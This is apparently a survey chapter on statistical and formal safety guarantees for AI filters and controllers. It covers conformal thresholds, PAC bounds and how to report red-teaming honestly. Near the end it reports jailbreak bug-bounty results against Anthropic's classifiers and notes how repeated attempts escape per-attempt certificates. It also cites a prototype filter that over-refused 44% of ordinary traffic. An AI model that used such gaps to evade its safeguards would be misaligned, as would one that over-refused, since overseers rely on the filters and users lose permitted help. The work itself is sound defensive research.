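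A rule of this kind guarantees less than most people want. It can ensure that no payment exceeds $50, but it can't tell a fraudulent $40 payment from a legitimate one. A learned filter may catch many of the fraudulent payments, and its developer should report that as a separate, weaker claim. If a learned classifier reads the conversation and decides which tools to enable, the deterministic claim covers only the largest set of tools the classifier could ever enable.

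## Calculating a failure probability from a model of the uncertainty

A deterministic claim about the braking robot needs a stopping distance that the robot never exceeds. Real brakes usually have no such limit, because the distance varies with the floor, the load and the battery, and very long stops are rare but possible. A developer can instead assume a probability distribution for the stopping distance and calculate how often the robot would hit something. The resulting probabilistic claim is only as accurate as the assumed distribution.

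Suppose the robot starts braking 1.5 metres from a wall, and its stopping distance has an average of 1 metre and a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the distances follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the chance of a collision is about 1 in 3.5 million. A Laplace distribution with the same average and standard deviation produces more extreme values, and the chance rises to about 1 in 2,400. A developer who knows only the average and standard deviation can guarantee that the chance is at most 1 in 26. A few hundred test stops would hardly distinguish the two distributions, because either would produce at most a handful of stops longer than 1.3 metres.

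The Gaussian-mixture certificates that Kezins and colleagues computed for guardrail classifiers have the same weakness. Attackers make it worse because they don't sample their prompts from the fitted distribution.

### Chance constraints and worst-case requirements

A worst-case requirement demands that the system stay safe under every disturbance in a stated range D. A chance constraint tolerates a small probability of failure, p. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to a whole run of T steps:

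P(xₜ is in the safe set for every t from 1 to T) ≥ 1 − p.

The two requirements are equivalent when p is zero and D contains exactly the disturbances that the assumed distribution can produce, apart from events of probability zero. When p is above zero, the chance constraint is easier to meet, because the filter can ignore the rarest gusts and interfere less often. With Gaussian noise, a gust can be of any strength, so a filter usually can't meet the worst-case requirement. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) seeks probabilistic guarantees for this reason.

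A worst-case proof can also support a probabilistic claim. Suppose the proof covers every gust up to a strength that the wind exceeds once in a million control steps. The proof then applies to every run without a stronger gust, so a run of 10,000 steps has at most a 1% chance of failing (10,000 × 1/1,000,000).

### A barrier bound for random disturbances

The barrier functions in the previous section were positive in the safe set. Those used for random disturbances usually have higher values closer to failure instead. In *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023), the function B is never negative and is at least 1 at every failure state. The developer also finds a constant c such that, from any safe state x, the value of B one step later, averaged over the assumed distribution of disturbances, is at most B(x) + c.

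To derive the bound, start at x₀ and freeze the value of B if the system fails. The expected value rises by at most c per step, so after T steps it is at most B(x₀) + cT. Every failed run has a value of at least 1, and every other run has a value of at least 0. The expected value is therefore at least as large as the probability of failure, which gives

P(failure within T steps) ≤ B(x₀) + cT.

With B(x₀) = 0.001, c = 0.000001 and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, or 1.1%. If the robot makes ten decisions a second, this covers a run of about 17 minutes. After about 28 hours the bound reaches 100% and is no longer informative. A better B can slow this growth, but Laurenti and Lahijanian note that when Gaussian noise is added to the state and the system has no region it is guaranteed to stay in, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. A probabilistic claim therefore has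 to specify the length of the run, whereas the deterministic barrier proof covered all future time.

The bound can also be far too high. In one of Laurenti and Lahijanian's examples, a point on a line moves at each step by a random Gaussian amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. It starts within 0.25 of zero and fails if it leaves the range from −1 to 1. The simple choice B(x) = x² gives c = 0.01 and B(x₀) ≤ 0.0625, so the bound for ten steps is about 16%. A polynomial they found by optimisation gives about 17%. The true probability from the worst starting point is about 1%. Much of the gap arises because c has to cover the largest expected rise in B at any safe state, including states the system rarely visits. Dividing the state space into small regions and calculating the chance of moving between them can give a tighter bound, but takes more computation.

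The same method works when the model of the system's motion is a neural network. In *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022) add Gaussian noise to a network's prediction of the next state. They split the safe set into regions and bound the network's output over each one, much as the verification tools in the previous section do, so that the condition on c holds at every safe state. The resulting probability is for the network plus the assumed noise, so it applies to the real machine only if the network's errors behave like that noise.

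### Failure per step and failure per run

If each step independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 steps is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. To keep the chance for the whole run below 1%, the developer needs a per-step chance of about 1 in a million.

Dependence between steps can raise or lower the chance that a run fails. If one robot in 10,000 has a broken sensor that makes it fail at every step, and the others never fail, the chance of failure is 1 in 10,000 both per step and per run. If every 10,000-step run instead has exactly one failure, at a random step, the chance per step is still 1 in 10,000, but every run fails. A developer who knows only the per-step figure therefore can't rule out failure in every run of this length.

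Kaypak and colleagues convert a per-step condition into a bound on the probability of failure during a run, but the bound weakens quickly as the run gets longer. They use the same kind of barrier h as in the previous section, but require its expected value after each step to be at least κ times its current value. In their experiments, κ = 0.95. With noise, a system whose margin shrinks by 5% per step can get so close to the boundary that a small disturbance pushes it across. The bound for K steps depends on κᴷ · h(x₀), and 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 5 × 10⁻²³, so for one of their 1,000-step simulated tasks the bound on the failure probability is practically 100%. The method outperformed its baselines in simulation, but that is an empirical result, not a guarantee.

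### Uncertainty from a Gaussian process

A Gaussian process is a learned model that estimates its own uncertainty. It fits a function to noisy measurements of how a machine moves. For each input x, it returns an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the measurements and larger further away. A filter can treat every value within βσ(x) of the estimate as possible, for some multiplier β, and reject a command if any of those values would make it unsafe.

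Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026), in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, prove theorems that justify such a band. If f is the true function and μₜ is the estimate after t measurements, they calculate a width ηₜ(x) such that

P(|f(x) − μₜ(x)| ≤ ηₜ(x) for every x and every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

This bound is uniform, meaning that one probability covers all inputs and times together. A pointwise bound gives the same probability for each input separately. Because a filter evaluates its model at thousands of inputs, a pointwise bound could still allow the band to be wrong for at least one of them almost always. To get a uniform bound, Teutsch and colleagues divide δ among the times and a grid of inputs, then use the model's smoothness to cover the gaps between grid points.

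Like the confidence level of a PAC-style claim, δ describes the chance of getting unlucky data, here data that make the band wrong somewhere, not how often the robot fails. A robot using such a band might never reach the inputs where the band is wrong, or it might fail on every run.

The theorem requires the right kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at different inputs are related. It also requires a known limit on the noise and a known upper bound on the function's norm, which measures how complicated the function is relative to the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that engineers currently have no way to derive that upper bound from what they usually know about a machine. The paper studies algorithms that tune a controller on real equipment while trying to avoid dangerous settings.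 Previous implementations replaced the proven band with a heuristic, usually β = 2, so "all theoretical safety guarantees are lost". In the paper's experiments, such heuristics led to significant violations of the band even under fairly benign conditions.

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) warns that guessing a very large norm bound can make the band so wide that the algorithm finds no new setting it can certify as safe. Fiedler and colleagues instead base safety on a Lipschitz constant and a strict noise limit, which engineers can more often justify from physics. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) keeps the norm but estimates it from data, and gives a safety proof for the resulting algorithm. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) takes a Bayesian approach and assumes that the true function is a random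 draw from the Gaussian process. This removes the norm bound, but the probability then depends on whether the assumed process describes possible machines well.

### Agreement between networks

Gaussian processes take a lot of computation on large data sets, so developers of filters for more complex systems often use an ensemble. They train several neural networks for the same task from different random starting weights and treat disagreement between their predictions as a sign of unfamiliar conditions. Ordinary training doesn't draw these networks at random from the correct distribution of possible models, so their disagreement may not measure the uncertainty accurately.

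*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which the networks agree although much remains unknown. In each round of a game, a hidden coin toss influences an outcome so that the two match 90% of the time. The networks see only data that the coin doesn't affect, so the best prediction is 50%, and all eight trained networks converge on it. Not knowing the toss accounts for 0.3681 nats (a unit of information) of uncertainty, but the ensemble's disagreement is only 0.00035 nats, about a thousand times too small. More training of the same kind would shrink the disagreement further.

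Young also proves that disagreement between the models can be too large. For linear models with more parameters than data points, the variance between the models depends on the scale of their random starting weights. Doubling that scale quadruples the variance, even if the data stay the same.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) shows that disagreement between networks also misses any error they all share. It estimates that models that share the first half of their training disagree about 63% less than independently trained ones. If a developer builds an ensemble by fine-tuning one base model several times, much of the members' agreement therefore probably comes from their shared training. Disagreement is still useful for deciding when to be cautious. In the larger public models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested, it predicted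 estimated error better than a single model's own uncertainty did. But turning it into a failure probability requires separate measurements of the model's error.

### A predictive filter with an ensemble

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) presents UPSi, a filter that uses an ensemble to protect a system while it learns by trial and error. At each step, UPSi looks for a short sequence of actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. It surrounds the predicted path with a tube, a series of regions intended to contain every state the system might reach. The tube must stay within the safety limits and end in a region where a known controller can keep the system safe.

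The tube must also stay inside a "certain set", where the networks agree closely enough. Each network predicts the next state and the amount of random noise. UPSi measures agreement by dividing the noise variance by the total variance, which includes the disagreement between networks, and requires the average ratio to exceed a threshold. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar idea and counts leaving the well-modelled region as a failure.

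Frauenknecht and colleagues prove a worst-case guarantee that the tube contains every reachable state if the noise has a strict limit and several other assumptions hold. Inside the certain set, the ensemble's average prediction must be correct and its noise estimate must never be too low. The engineers must also know how quickly the system's behaviour can change from one state to the next. But the ensemble's members can agree closely even when their average prediction is wrong. *Position* (2025) shows that an ensemble with a systematic bias can overestimate the noise and have too little disagreement among its members. Both errors would raise UPSi's ratio and make a badly modelled region look certain, although the extra noise would also widen the tube.

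In a simulation of a cart balancing a pole, the tube contained all 100,000 simulated runs, but this test assumed that the required constants were known and that the model was inside its certain set. The researchers' learning experiments used a simpler tube, which treats the noise as Gaussian and cuts it off at a chosen probability level. They acknowledge that this and other simplifications break the formal guarantee, so the results of these experiments support only an empirical claim about the simplified filter. They tested it on a pendulum, the cart and a drone with 12 state variables, using eight random seeds for each. UPSi had fewer safety violations than XMPSC, an earlier ensemble-based filter, and earned similar rewards. The improvement was larger for the cart and the drone than for the pendulum. Solving the planning problem is still slow, and the researchers leave real-time use and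 hardware for future work.

### When an average hides a condition

Critics of probabilistic guarantees object that a small average failure probability can hide the condition that matters most. Suppose one delivery run in 1,000 crosses a wet loading ramp, and the robot always crashes there and never crashes anywhere else. It is true that at most 1 run in 1,000 ends in a collision, but that figure greatly understates the danger to someone standing on the ramp.

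The developer can answer by making a separate claim for each condition, such as at most 1 collision in 1,000 runs on dry floors and at most 1 in 1,000 on the wet ramp. The robot in the example would fail the second claim. Laurenti and Lahijanian's definition of safety already accounts for the worst starting state, because it uses the lowest probability of staying safe from any permitted start, but it still averages over disturbances. If the model treats a wet floor as random noise, the ramp's higher risk is again averaged with the lower risk on dry floors. To avoid this, the developer has to include wetness in the state or repeat the calculation with a distribution measured on wet floors.

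Learning about a condition takes data from that condition. Young shows in a version of the coin example that if a condition makes up a share η of the data, the number of samples needed to learn about it grows in proportion to 1/η. If one ordinary delivery in a thousand involves a wet ramp, a thousand deliveries have about a 37% chance of including no wet-ramp run at all. Collecting 200 wet-ramp runs would take about 200,000 deliveries, or 200 test runs if the engineers wet the ramp themselves.

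Deliberate testing takes much less effort, but it works only for conditions that someone has thought to list, and the list grows quickly when conditions combine. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as wet floor, heavy load and worn tyres, make 1,024 combinations, which would need about 205,000 test runs at 200 each. Developers therefore have to decide which combinations are dangerous enough to need their own claim. The rest count only toward the average, as does any condition that nobody foresaw.

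## Bounding the failure rate from random samples

A developer can bound the failure rate without assuming a particular distribution by drawing random cases from the conditions the filter will face, running the filter on each and counting the failures. The count supports a PAC-style claim that, with confidence 1 − β, the failure rate is at most ε. This claim assumes that each case comes independently from the same distribution as future cases and that someone labels each outcome correctly. The bound does not cover traffic that has changed since the test.

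### From a count of failures to a bound

Suppose the true failure rate is p and the developer draws N independent cases. The chance of seeing k failures or fewer is

Σ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of N. This sum falls as p rises, because a worse filter is less likely to produce so few failures. The developer sets ε to the value of p at which the sum equals β. If the true rate is above ε, a count of k or lower had a chance of less than β, so the procedure gives a false bound for at most a share β of all possible samples. Statisticians call this the Clopper–Pearson bound.

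With no failures, only the first term remains, and the condition becomes (1 − ε)ᴺ = β. For a failure rate of at most 0.1% at 95% confidence, N must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, or 2,994.2, so the developer needs 2,995 clean samples. At 95% confidence, N clean samples support a bound of approximately 3/N.

If a run fails, the developer can still bound the failure rate, but the bound must be looser or based on more runs. One failure in 2,995 runs supports a bound of about 0.16%. To claim a bound of 0.1%, the developer needs 4,742 runs with one failure, 6,294 with two and about 17,000 with ten.

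Increasing confidence takes far fewer additional samples than tightening the bound on the failure rate, ε. With ε at 0.1%, cutting β from 5% to one in a million raises the number of clean samples needed from 2,995 to 13,809. Cutting ε to one in a million, at 95% confidence, takes about three million clean samples.

### Three vehicles and 3.7 million starting states

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) applies the binomial bound to a learned collision-avoidance system. Three simulated vehicles drive at constant speed and can only steer. Each has two position coordinates and a heading, so there are nine state variables, too many for the grid methods that compute a maximal safe set. For each starting state, a neural network estimates how far from a collision the vehicles will be at their closest if they steer as well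 as possible. The learned safe set contains the states whose estimate is above a chosen level. The network also supplies the steering commands.

The researchers drew 3,684,118 random states from the learned safe set and simulated the vehicles from each one. Two vehicles collided in 731 of the simulations, so 99.980% of the sampled states were safe. The binomial formula then gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the whole set is safe. A caption in the paper mistakenly calls the 99.979% a "confidence", when the confidence is 90%.

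The 99.979% is the share of sampled starting states that led to no collision in simulation, not the chance that a trip ends safely. The simulation has no disturbances, so a starting state that leads to a collision does so every time. The share also depends on how the researchers sampled the states. If real traffic brings vehicles into states that lead to collisions more often than the sampling did, the real collision rate will be higher, even if the simulator is perfect.

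An earlier method from the same researchers could verify a set only if the sample contained no collisions, so a few bad states forced them to shrink the set a great deal. The newer method allows some collisions in the sample but gives a weaker bound. With β fixed at 10⁻¹⁶, lowering the safety level from 99.999% to 99.974% let them enlarge the verified set from a volume of 0.56 to 0.81, so the filter would interfere in far fewer states. But the permitted share of unsafe states rose from 1 in 100,000 to 26 in 100,000. Whether the larger set justifies that increase depends on how harmful a collision would be.

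Better training can improve both the safety level and the size of the safe set. Lin and Bansal retrained the network on simulated outcomes, with extra weight on states it had wrongly called safe. For a rocket that must land while avoiding no-go zones, the original network had no verifiable safe set at a level of 99.99%, and the retrained one had a set with a volume of 0.19. For the three vehicles, the volume rose only from 0.782 to 0.8.

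### Choosing a design from the samples

The binomial bound requires the developer to fix the filter before drawing the sample, whereas the scenario approach lets the developer use the sample to choose the design. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to prove properties of a system from data, gives the standard theorem for the scenario approach. The developer writes the safety requirement as a constraint on the design's parameters, draws N random states, and picks the best design that meets the constraint at every sampled state.

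The theorem requires the constraint to be convex, which means that any blend of two acceptable designs is also acceptable. If the design has d adjustable numbers, then with confidence 1 − β it violates the constraint on at most a share ε of states, provided that

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to d − 1.

This is the binomial formula with d − 1 in place of the number of failures. In a convex problem, at most d of the samples determine the solution, and removing any of the others would not change it. Those others therefore work much like a clean test set. A design with 11 adjustable numbers needs as many samples as a fixed design that fails ten times in testing, or about 17,000 for a bound of 0.1% at 95% confidence. A simpler formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d), gives about 28,000.

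Samari and colleagues warn that the guarantee contains two nested probabilities. Developers can make the outer one, β, negligible, but the inner one, ε, allows violations on some states, which may be rare but critical. Bringing ε to zero with a finite sample requires another assumption, such as the Lipschitz constant used in the grid proofs described earlier. The samples must also come from independent runs, which are slow and disruptive to carry out on real equipment, so the approach mainly suits simulators.

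The constraints on a neural network are not convex when all its weights can vary. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by freezing every layer except the last, which makes the search for weights a linear program. They compare this sampling method with one that bounds the network over every cell of a partition and so leaves no exceptions. The cell method was practical only up to about five state variables, while the sampling method worked with at least ten.

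The sampling method leaves a small region where the certificate's conditions may fail, and the proof doesn't cover a run that passes through it. A developer who has shown that 99.9% of states meet these conditions therefore can't claim that 99.9% of runs are safe. Lin and Bansal avoided this problem by simulating the whole run from each sampled state.

### Sampling disturbances for longer runs

Engineers sometimes know a machine's equations but not the distribution of disturbances such as gusts or slips. In *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026) replace the unknown distribution with independent samples of the disturbance. They search for a barrier function that meets its condition at every safe state under every sampled disturbance. A PAC theorem then limits the chance that a new disturbance breaks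 the condition, and from this they bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps. They derive versions of the bound using the scenario approach, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity. The last two measure how flexible a family of barrier functions is. A more flexible family needs more samples, because it can fit a small sample by luck.

Like other per-step bounds, this one weakens as the run gets longer. The chance that all K steps go right is at least (1 − ε)ᴷ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 95% for 50 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

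In November 2026, Wu, Ong and Xue extended the guarantee to unlimited time in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* by combining a deterministic proof with one based on samples. They first compute an inner set that no disturbance within a known range can push the system out of, which requires no samples. They then use sampled disturbances to show that the system is likely to reach the inner set within K steps without leaving the safe set. K is finite because the barrier must grow by a fixed factor at each step but has an upper limit. Once inside the inner set, the system is safe forever, so the bound for all future time is (1 − ε)ᴷ.

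The simple scenario formula gives the number of samples needed. With 20 adjustable numbers, 99% confidence and ε = 0.001, the developer needs about 49,000 sampled disturbances. If K is 50, the system then stays safe forever with a probability of at least 95%. Raising that probability to 99% means reducing ε to 0.0002, which takes about 246,000 samples.

The method requires exact equations and strict limits on the disturbances. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, a starting state can have any chance of staying safe forever only if such an inner set exists. Adding Gaussian noise to the state rules out such a set in a bounded safe region, which is consistent with Laurenti and Lahijanian's result.

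### What a conformal threshold promises

Split conformal prediction sets a threshold using a calibration set. Suppose a filter gives each prompt a danger score and blocks those that score at or above a threshold. The developer wants the filter to miss at most 5% of harmful prompts, so they score a calibration set of 99 harmful prompts and set the threshold at the fifth-lowest score.

A new harmful prompt brings the total number of scores to 100. If the prompts are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from first to hundredth. The filter misses the new prompt only if the prompt's score is among the lowest five, which has a 5% chance. A poor filter gets the same guarantee, but its threshold will be so low that it also blocks many harmless prompts.

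The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The developer has only one set, and the threshold it produces has a fixed miss rate, no matter how many people use the filter. With 99 prompts, about 44% of calibration sets lead to a miss rate above 5%, and roughly one in ten leads to a miss rate above 8%. Other sets lead to miss rates below 5%, which brings the average back to 5%.

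To make a claim about the actual threshold, the developer can choose a stricter one. If they use the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest, the miss rate is at most 5% with 96% confidence. This is a calibration-conditional guarantee, while a guarantee about the average miss rate is called marginal coverage. The stricter threshold has an average miss rate of 2%, but it blocks more harmless prompts.

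The 96% comes from the same binomial sum as before, with N = 99 and k = 1, because one calibration prompt falls below the threshold. Lin and Bansal prove that split conformal prediction is a scenario problem with one adjustable number, the threshold, in which the developer discards the k most extreme samples, which is why the same sum applies. For their vehicles, the average figure is 99.980%, and the figure for the sample they drew is 99.979% at 90% confidence. The distinction hardly matters with millions of samples but matters a great deal with the few hundred labelled attacks that many developers of language-model filters have.

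### Tuning a language-model filter to a target risk

Conformal risk control extends the recipe to other kinds of loss, provided the loss lies between 0 and 1 and never falls when the filter becomes more permissive. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that operates a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. A trained model gives each proposed action a risk score, and the system carries out the action if the score is at most τ. Otherwise, a second model decides whether to stop, ask the user or have the agent reconsider.

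For each of n labelled actions, the loss is 1 if the action is harmful and its score is at most τ, and 0 otherwise. The developer picks the largest τ for which

(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next, unseen action as a failure. With 999 calibration actions and α = 0.01, the developer can raise τ as long as the filter lets through at most nine harmful calibration actions. If the actions are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next action is then at most 1%. Like marginal coverage, this bound holds on average over calibration sets.

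Feng and colleagues say that setting α = 0.01 ensures that, on average, no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. The formula supports a weaker claim, because it divides by all proposed actions, including those the filter stopped. If the filter lets only a fifth of the proposals through, up to 5% of the actions the agent carries out could be harmful. Also, if only 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, a filter that lets everything through already meets the 1% target.

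The researchers also tested the system on 150 harmful tasks that people wrote separately from the calibration data. The theorem doesn't cover these tasks, so the results are empirical. The filtered agent had a harm rate of 4.37%, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, an agent with no filter. However, the filtered agent responded correctly on 80% of tasks, compared with 44% for AutoGLM. Meeting a risk target doesn't show that a filter made the agent safer than it would be without one.

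The unit counted can also be smaller than an action. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each role that a field plays in a tool call, and treats individual fields as the exchangeable units. This lets a developer be stricter about a payment's recipient than about its memo line. But if a call has ten fields, each with a 1% target, together they allow a bad field in up to 10% of calls. *C-SafeGen* (2026) applies conformal bounds to whole answers, with a guardrail that checks the text claim by claim as the model writes it. Its theorems give either the risk for a chosen setting or the settings that meet a chosen risk.

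Many developers build a filter by instructing a general language model to answer "block" or "allow". Such a filter produces no score to put a threshold on, so developers can adjust only the instruction. In *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) generate many candidate instructions and compute a Clopper–Pearson bound on the share of attacks the filter misses with each one. Among the instructions with a bound below the target, they choose the one that lets the most harmless traffic through.

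In their tests on two collections of prompt-injection attacks (hidden or direct commands that try to take over a model), every certified instruction met its target on fresh data. With a 10% target on the harder collection, one certified filter missed 1% of attacks but allowed only 78% of harmless inputs. The original instruction missed 38% of attacks and allowed 93% of harmless inputs. The certificate covers a single attempt drawn from the sampled distribution, so it doesn't limit an attacker's success over repeated attempts.

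### The least a filter must withhold

Some targets require blocking a large share of the traffic, whatever the threshold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the minimum share. Let μ be the average loss without a filter and α the target for the average loss per released output. Unlike this target, the one for the phone agent does not divide by released outputs only.

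Suppose the filter releases a share r of outputs. The released outputs contribute at most αr to the average loss. The withheld outputs contribute at most 1 − r, because no loss is greater than 1. Together they make up μ, so

μ ≤ αr + (1 − r).

Rearranging gives a floor on the share that the filter withholds:

1 − r ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

With μ = 0.24 and α = 0.10, the floor is 0.14 / 0.90, or 15.6%. Suppose 240 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. A perfect filter that withholds 156 of the wrong ones releases 844 outputs with 84 errors, just under 10%. If it withheld only 155, just over 10% of the released outputs would be wrong. A real filter also withholds some good outputs by mistake, so it has to withhold more than 156.

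A better underlying model can lower this floor because it has a lower μ, but more calibration data or a tighter bound can't. The μ of 0.24 comes from a 72-billion-parameter model that picked out names in news text. A 3-billion-parameter model had a μ of 0.42 on the same task, which raises the floor to 35.6%. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target, with targets of 20% or less, and the most powerful of three bounds certified only 80.

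These experiments concern extraction, question answering and classification, but the algebra applies to harm filters too. In ordinary chatbot traffic, μ is usually far below any sensible target, so the floor is zero. The floor matters when much of the traffic is hostile or when an agent makes many mistakes. A developer should estimate μ before choosing a target, and again for each new group of users.

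### Bounds from the training data

The bounds so far need labelled cases that the developer kept out of training. PAC-Bayes bounds can use the training data itself, which is attractive when harmful examples are scarce. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior P, a probability distribution over possible settings of the network's weights. Training produces a second distribution, Q. The bound depends on KL(Q‖P), a measure of how far training moved Q away from P. If networks drawn from Q make no errors on N training cases, then with confidence 1 − β their average failure rate is at most

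1 − exp(−[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/β)] / N).

With N = 10,000, β = 0.05 and a KL of 10, the bound is 0.18%. For large networks, the KL is often in the thousands because training changes many weights. A KL of 5,000 raises the bound to 39%, which is valid but too loose to be useful. A separate test set of 10,000 cases with no failures would support a bound of 0.03% for the same filter. The PAC-Bayes bound also describes the average over networks drawn at random from Q, whereas a company normally deploys one fixed network. A developer who can set aside a separate test set will usually get a stronger and simpler claim from it.

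### Four ways to lose the guarantee

A developer can compute any of these bounds correctly and still have no guarantee, because the calculation can't show whether the sample was random. An auditor has to check that from records of how the sample was drawn.

Reusing calibration data is probably the easiest mistake to make. Suppose a filter fails on 12 of 3,000 cases. The developer retrains it on those 12, runs the same 3,000 again, sees no failures and claims a failure rate of at most 0.1%. If the retraining fixed only those particular cases, a fresh sample of 3,000 would show about 12 failures again. The warning sign is that the filter was changed after its calibration set was first used. Conformal and scenario methods also use the sample to choose a design, but their formulas loosen the bound to account for each adjustable number, and no such formula covers informal repairs.

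Jawad and colleagues show how to reuse data safely. Their second method rewrites its instructions in response to earlier certificates, so it limits what each check reveals. It first computes a bound from the training data and, if that bound misses the target, does not use the protected set. Otherwise, it compares the bound with one from the protected set. If the training bound is more conservative, the method reports only that bound. If not, it reports a rounded figure and deducts from a fixed budget, and the search ends when the budget runs out. This method certified an instruction in all 12 prompt-injection settings, while the simpler method, which fixes its candidates in advance, failed to do so in four.

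Trying many versions and reporting the best one inflates the chance of a false claim. Suppose a developer tests 20 filters, each on its own 2,995 cases, and each has a true failure rate just above 0.1%. Each filter has about a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one shows none is about 64%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides β by the number of versions. Each of the 20 filters then needs 5,989 cases without a failure instead of 2,995. Auditors should ask how many versions the developer evaluated, because the published result covers only the best one.

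Thresholds allow a less demanding remedy. Kotte tests them in a fixed order, from the strictest to the most permissive, each at the full β, and stops at the first one that fails. This procedure can certify a threshold that is too risky only if it mistakenly passes the first such threshold in the order, which has a probability of at most β no matter how many thresholds follow.

Samples that depend on one another make a test look larger than it is. Suppose a team writes 60 harmful prompts and has a program reword each one 50 times, giving 3,000 cases. If all the rewordings of a prompt pass or fail together, the team has only 60 independent cases, and a test with no failures supports a bound of 4.9% instead of 0.1%. Failures that cluster by author, template or session suggest this problem. The steps an agent takes within a task are also related, so it is safer to count each task as one case.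 Feng and colleagues keep whole tasks together when they divide their data, which stops near-copies from appearing in both the calibration and test sets but does not make the steps independent.

Testers can also go wrong by stopping when the results look good. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 runs but extends the test to 4,742 after one failure, hoping to see no more, and to 6,294 after a second. Each sample size is valid if chosen in advance. But if the true failure rate is just above 0.1%, having three chances to pass raises the probability of a false claim from 5% to about 9%, and further extensions of this kind raise it more.

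Kotte uses a betting method that starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each case by 1 + κ(α − loss), where κ is the size of the bet, which the tester sets before seeing the case. If the true risk is α or higher, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/β is at most β. The tester can therefore check after every case and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 1/β. With α = 0.001, β = 0.05 and a constant κ of 0.5, this takes 5,993 clean cases, about twice as many as the fixed-size test, and each failure adds about 1,385 more.

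A tester who uses the fixed-size formula should write down the sample size before starting. Without such a plan, an auditor should be suspicious of a report of exactly 4,742 runs with one failure.

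## Reporting tests and red-teaming without overclaiming

Safety claims about most filters around the most capable language models are empirical, meaning they report what happened in stated tests. Proofs can't yet cover networks of that size or a failure as loosely defined as harmful text. A PAC-style claim needs a random sample of future attacks, which nobody can draw because attackers haven't yet decided what to try. Developers therefore pay people to attack the filter (red-teaming), run collections of known attacks against it, and publish the results.

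### What a test record can support

The statement "we saw no failure" describes what happened during testing. To support it, a developer needs complete logs, a count of the attempts, and a judge who would have recognised a failure.

Saying that a filter passed a test means that its results met a standard. To make that claim, the developer has to set the pass mark before testing, keep the filter unchanged throughout, and disclose any other tests the filter failed.

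The claim that the filter will rarely fail in use is a prediction. Supporting it requires either a random sample of real use or an argument that real users will be no better at defeating the filter than the testers were. It also requires evidence that neither the filter nor its users will change much.

A filter can pass a test in which testers saw failures, if the pass mark allows some. This happened in Anthropic's first large red-teaming programme for its classifiers.

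### Anthropic's tests in 2025

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues describe a two-month bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting method that gets past the safeguards on almost any question in a subject. An answer counted if it had at least half the relevant detail of an unprotected model's answers. The top prize was $15,000.

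The filter passed because none of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, although nine contained answers to more than six. When answers had to be as detailed as an unprotected model's, the best single report contained five, and the best participant had six across all their reports. It is therefore accurate to report that nobody found a universal jailbreak, but not that nobody got harmful information.

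This prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to deploy. Anthropic then trained the improved version, which added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals. The evidence for that version came from automated tests. According to Anthropic, 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. No single filter had both the "thousands of hours of red-teaming" and the 0.38-point increase, because the bounty participants had attacked only the prototype.

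One bounty report looked like a complete success until Anthropic traced it to a software error, which let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Sharma and colleagues did not count this as a failure of the classifier. Excluding it is reasonable for a claim about the classifier, but a user would still have received the text, so it has to count as a failure in a claim about the whole system.

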